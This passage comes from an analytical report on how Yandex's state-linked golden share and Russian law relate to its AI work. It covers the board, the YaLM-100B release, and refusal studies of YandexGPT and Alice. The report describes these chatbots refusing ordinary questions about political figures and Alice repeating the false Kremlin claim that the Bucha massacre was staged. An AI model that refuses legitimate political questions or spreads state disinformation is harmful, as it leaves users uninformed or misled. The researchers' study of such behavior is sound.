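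That month a 6.8% stake also passed from Alexander Kalin to new owners. The transfer would need consent only if it took a new owner's total holding above the 10% cap, whether or not the shares had originally come from Yandex N.V. A buyer of the entire stake would have to own more than 3.2% already to exceed the cap. If the Russian charter counts connected owners together, as the Dutch rules did, shares held by the buyer's partners would count towards that 3.2%.

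### The directors and their ties to the state

The Russian parent company's board has ten seats, nine of which were filled at the end of 2025. Andrey Betin is the board member with the clearest connection to the state. According to Yandex, he is executive director of "Russia is a country of opportunities", a non-profit organisation that Putin founded by decree in 2018. Another board member, Alexey Yakovitsky, formerly headed the investment arm of the state-owned bank VTB.

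Yandex's published list of directors does not show who appointed each one. Betin and Yakovitsky are the most likely Foundation appointees, because they were its two Designated Directors at Yandex N.V., the Dutch company, when it agreed the sale. Betin joined the Dutch board in 2023 and held the seat that first went to Komissarov, the ally of the Kremlin official Kiriyenko. Both men were due to leave that board at the first stage of the sale and have served on the Russian company's board since June 2024.

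Yandex classes Betin and Yakovitsky as independent directors. It defines an independent director as someone with no affiliation with the company, its major shareholders, business partners, competitors or other stakeholders. In practice, the definition has not excluded someone who works for an organisation founded by the president.

Other directors have closer ties to the buyers than to the state. Pavel Dengin is a deputy chief executive of Infinitum, Prass's depositary. Anton Sychev is finance director of Litasco Middle East, part of Lukoil's trading business. Yandex reclassified both as independent in 2025, after the fund distributed its shares and some of the owners changed. The chair, Svetlana Yachevskaya, is a lawyer. Savinovsky is the only executive on the board.

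The Foundation's two directors cannot win a vote alone, but Chachava's departure may have given them more leverage. The board needs at least seven members to make decisions. Assuming no other changes in 2026, it now has eight, so if both Foundation appointees resigned, it could not make decisions until someone filled a vacant seat.

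## What the safeguards meant for Yandex's AI work

The golden share let its holder block some of Yandex's decisions and, from 2019, choose some of the people who made them. Both powers could influence the company's AI work, but the share never let its holder order what a product did.

| Power under the 2019 arrangement | Kind of influence | Possible effect on AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership cap and veto over a sale of the business | Blocking | Keep out an investor or buyer who wants the models |
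| Oversight of technology transfers, foreign access to data, data policies and foreign agreements | Blocking | Keep software and user data out of foreign hands |
| Two directors, and a veto over candidates for four more seats | Choosing people | Two votes on AI budgets and strategy |
| Temporary replacement of the head of Yandex LLC | Choosing people | Change who runs the main Russian company |

Sberbank's golden share gave it only vetoes over large stakes and a sale. In the Russian parent company, the Foundation now has the ownership cap and two directors.

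None of the listed powers concerned how Yandex trained its models, how it tested them for safety, or what they answered. The Public Interest Foundation's charter also limited it to holding its two stakes, using the rights attached to them, and carrying out activities that directly served its purpose, which was the success of Yandex's business.

The Foundation's power to replace the head of Yandex LLC was the closest it came to being able to give orders. Because "national security" was undefined, the Foundation could in theory have called a chatbot's answers a violation and given Yandex a week to change them. If Yandex refused, an interim head could have told the engineers to make the changes. There is no documented case of the Foundation declaring a Special Situation, over AI or anything else.

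### The release of YaLM-100B

In June 2022 Yandex published the weights of YaLM-100B, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model on their own computers. The licence allowed free use by anyone, including foreign companies.

The Public Interest Committee had to consider transfers of material intellectual property to foreigners, though whether publication counted as a transfer is debatable. Publication gave foreigners a working copy that Yandex could never take back. If the aim was to keep Russian technology in Russian hands, publication undermined it more than a sale to one foreign buyer would have.

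However, Yandex kept its copyright and could continue using the model. It could also invoke the exemption for ordinary business, since it had already published the ClickHouse database and the CatBoost machine-learning library on similar terms. The exemption probably applied, because otherwise the committee would have had to rule on routine engineering decisions.

Nobody stopped the release, but it is unclear whether the committee approved or even discussed it. If Yandex needed approval and did not have it, the Foundation could have declared a Special Corporate Situation. Yandex could have cancelled a sale within the 60 days allowed, but it could not have recalled files that people had already downloaded, so in practice it would have needed the Foundation to approve the release afterwards.

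### The division of the AI businesses in 2024

When Yandex N.V. sold its Russian business, it kept four companies, which Yandex described in its circular to shareholders:

- Nebius AI, which rents out computing power for AI and has a data centre in Finland;
- Toloka AI, which supplies labelled data for training models;
- Avride, which develops self-driving cars and delivery robots;
- TripleTen, which teaches technology skills online.

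These businesses and their parent employed about 1,300 of the group's more than 26,000 people. Many of the 1,300 had moved out of Russia since February 2022. Nebius AI's team of more than 400 included people who had built language models that by then had over 50 million users.

The Dutch company, Nebius, kept experienced developers but lost the right to use much of their earlier work. The buyer received all the intellectual property that the Russian companies had created, and Nebius got only temporary licences, for various fixed periods in 2024. Yandex warned shareholders that developing replacements might be expensive. For five years, Nebius also could not compete with the main Russian businesses anywhere in the world or, with some exceptions, hire their staff.

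The Foundation could have blocked this division by refusing to consent to the sale. It may also have had a say over the licences, because even a transfer from Yandex LLC to its Dutch parent needed approval. The terms served the purpose of the 2019 rule on intellectual property, but that is not proof that the Foundation bargained for them, since any buyer of a technology business would want the technology and some protection from competition by the seller. No record shows that the Foundation asked for changes.

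The state could protect Yandex's AI work in Russia more directly through the government commission that had to approve the sale than through the golden share. The commission's guidelines provided for performance targets, including keeping a business's main activities, technical resources and employees.

The sale also ended the Foundation's power over Nebius. In July 2026 the US chipmaker Nvidia disclosed a 9.3% stake in Nebius, according to Коммерсантъ's *Nvidia сообщила о 9,3-процентной доле в Nebius Group Аркадия Воложа* (2026). Under the 2019 rules, Nvidia would have needed the Foundation's consent to reach 10%.

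The Russian business's ownership cap covers shares in the parent company, so it would not by itself stop an investor from buying part of a subsidiary. In November 2026 Yandex replaced Yandex LLC with a new company, Distributsiya, in its contracts for office software and changed the terms of its Alice AI service for businesses, according to CNews' *Создана спецкомпания, куда «Яндекс» отправит миллиарды, заработанные на «убийце» Microsoft 365* (2026). The new company's ultimate owners are hidden. Experts suspected that Yandex was preparing to bring in an investor or float parts of the business, so the cap's limited scope may soon matter.

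### Training on Russian users' data

The committee's power over user data mostly concerned access by foreigners. Yandex LLC could train a model in Russia on Russian users' searches without asking the committee, unless doing so required a change to a data policy. Sending those searches abroad for labelling with users' names attached would have needed the committee's approval, unless the data policies already allowed it. There is no documented case of the committee ruling on training data.

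Yandex appears to draw on its users' activity in training its AI. It trained Alice AI, the 2025 version of its assistant, on "millions of tasks" that people handle every day with search, assistants and other Yandex services, according to Yandex's *Alice, what’s new?* (2025). The company did not say whether these were real requests or examples modelled on them, or whether it had removed personal details. Real requests probably at least guided the choice of tasks.

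By then the Public Interest Committee was not one of the Russian parent company's standing committees, so a change to the data policies probably no longer needed separate approval from the Foundation's directors. They could still raise it at a board meeting.

### Political refusals

YandexGPT and Alice, the assistant built on Yandex's models, often decline to discuss politics. The largest test of such refusals is by Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They asked 14 models to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in each official UN language the model supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

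YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat refused to answer very often in Russian, and both refused most often about people born in Russia. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which is harder to explain by Russian politics. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, a son of the former US president, it replied that many websites covered the topic, and it linked to Yandex's search page.

Both Russian models sometimes gave the same word-for-word refusal for many different people. Noels and colleagues took this as a sign that a separate filter replaces the model's answer with a prepared message. YandexGPT also refused in varied wording more often than most models did. Those refusals may come from its training or from not knowing who a person was. The researchers cautioned that such tests often cannot establish whether a company intended the result.

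A high refusal rate can also reflect general caution, so *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of Chinese and US models, compared political requests with non-political ones. Noels and colleagues asked only about political figures, so they could not make that comparison. But general caution would not explain why the Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia.

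The results for GigaChat suggest that this pattern can arise without the Foundation, which had no rights over Sberbank. The comparison is imperfect because the state controls Sberbank, and state ownership might have the same effect there as some other pressure has at Yandex.

A smaller test by Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research group Policy Genome, found a different pattern. He put seven questions about Russian war narratives to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 answers. Respublica reported that Alice supported the Kremlin's version in six of its seven Russian answers, including the false claim that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged. Samokhodskyi wrote in the Kyiv Independent that it refused to answer six of the seven questions in English.

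Seven answers per language is a small sample, but Euronews journalists reported a similar result when they repeated the Bucha question. Alice often refused to answer in English and Ukrainian but gave the false account in Russian (Euronews, 2026).

Samokhodskyi concluded that Russia had deployed AI as a "cognitive weapon". His test shows what Alice told users, but not who decided it should give those answers. Alice does answer some questions about the war. In July 2026 Russia Matters asked five chatbots when the war had begun, and Alice gave the date of the full-scale invasion, 24 February 2022.

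The two larger tests are less contradictory than they look. Noels and colleagues asked the YandexGPT 4 Lite model about people, while Samokhodskyi, testing after Yandex had launched Alice AI, asked the consumer assistant about disputed events. Yandex may also have changed its approach between the tests.

Russian officials had asked for a change in how chatbots handled political questions. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential human rights council, complained that Yandex's assistant Alice and VK's assistant Marusia would not answer questions about Bucha or the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). He pointed out that ChatGPT did answer them. Earlier that month Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward"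 for avoiding questions about the seizure of Russian assets and the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera.

Less than two years later, Alice was answering such questions in Russian with the Kremlin's version. Yandex may have given in to pressure, but a new model or new training data could also explain the change. No published order links the complaints to the change, and there is no sign that the Foundation took part.

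### Law, state contracts and informal pressure

Russian law gives Yandex a strong reason to control what its chatbots tell people about the war. Since March 2022, spreading "false information" about the armed forces has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Because Yandex has staff in Moscow, it is safer for its chatbots to refuse a question than to contradict the Defence Ministry, and safest for them to repeat the official version.

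The state could achieve a lot without the golden share, as the case of Yandex's news service shows. Deputies pressed Yandex over its news rankings in 2019, and in 2022 the company sold its news aggregator and its recommendation service, Zen, to VK, formerly Mail.ru Group. The Foundation probably had no veto over this sale. The rule on transfers to foreigners did not apply because VK was under Russian control, and the two services fell well short of substantially all of Yandex's assets.

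The security services did not need the Foundation to obtain data either. In 2019 the news outlet RBC reported that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had demanded encryption keys for Yandex's e-mail and file storage. The Foundation did not yet exist, and its later powers did not include making or refusing such demands.

State AI programmes rely more on incentives. Presidential Decree No. 490, issued in October 2019, set out a national AI strategy to 2030 that promised more research and better access to data and computing power. In 2021 Yandex, Sberbank and other companies signed a voluntary code of AI ethics. Taking part in such schemes gives a company reasons to stay on good terms with the government, but there is no evidence that the strategy or the code dictated what YandexGPT could generate.

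The state gained more direct influence in July 2026, when Putin signed a law on large AI models. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the law covers general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Yandex's YaLM-100B has 100 billion parameters.

The law creates two privileged categories of AI model, "sovereign" and "national", which only Russian companies can develop. A sovereign model must use only Russian components, while a national model may include foreign open-source ones. Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values", according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026).

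The developer of such a model must have its compliance confirmed under a procedure set by the government. In return, the developer may train the model on lawfully available copyrighted works and on data from federal information systems, according to Linux.org.ru's summary of the law (2026). The summary predicts that state bodies and critical infrastructure will have to use models from these categories. Where this is required, organisations can keep the models they already use until September 2032.

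This procedure could let the state influence a model's answers in a way the golden share never did. A company could avoid it by giving up the privileges, and a draft from June did not even ban foreign models, according to Izvestia's *Отборная модель* (2026). But a company that wants state customers may have little choice but to go through the procedure.

How much the check will affect answers depends on rules that are not yet final. The law has only 13 articles and leaves the details to later regulations (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). In late November, the digital ministry and industry specialists drafted a package of documents on large models (Vedomosti, *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ*, 2026).

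The two categories may also favour Sberbank. Sources cited in SecurityLab's article on the revised AI bill (2026) expected Sberbank's model to qualify as sovereign and Yandex's only as national. The government will decide where each kind is acceptable, and if it reserves some contracts for sovereign models, Sberbank could compete for work that Yandex cannot. If Sberbank had kept the golden share, its conflict of interest would now extend to language models.

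### A lever in reserve or a buffer

The state may have kept the Foundation as a way to intervene in emergencies. A manager who knows that a board can remove him may avoid provoking it, so the board could influence him without using that power. The vague national security clause and the Kremlin ties of several people on the two boards support this interpretation. So does the Foundation's survival after Russian owners took over in 2024.

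According to the other reading, the Foundation kept the state at a distance. Yandex accepted narrow, written powers for the Foundation in place of a bill that threatened the company's ownership, and Yandex's managers kept running the products. The Foundation could remove the head of Yandex LLC only with broad agreement among its members. When two officials, Fadeyev and Medvedev, wanted different answers from Alice, they complained in public. This suggests that neither man could quietly get his way through the Foundation, although Kremlin staff with closer links to its members might have been able to.

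For AI, the second reading is better supported. The refusals also appear at Sberbank, where the Foundation has no power, and criminal law gives Yandex sufficient reason to be cautious about the war. The first reading is hard to rule out because a private warning from a Foundation member might leave no public trace. Minutes or a former manager's account showing that Yandex had changed a model to avoid a Special Situation would strengthen it, but no such evidence is public.
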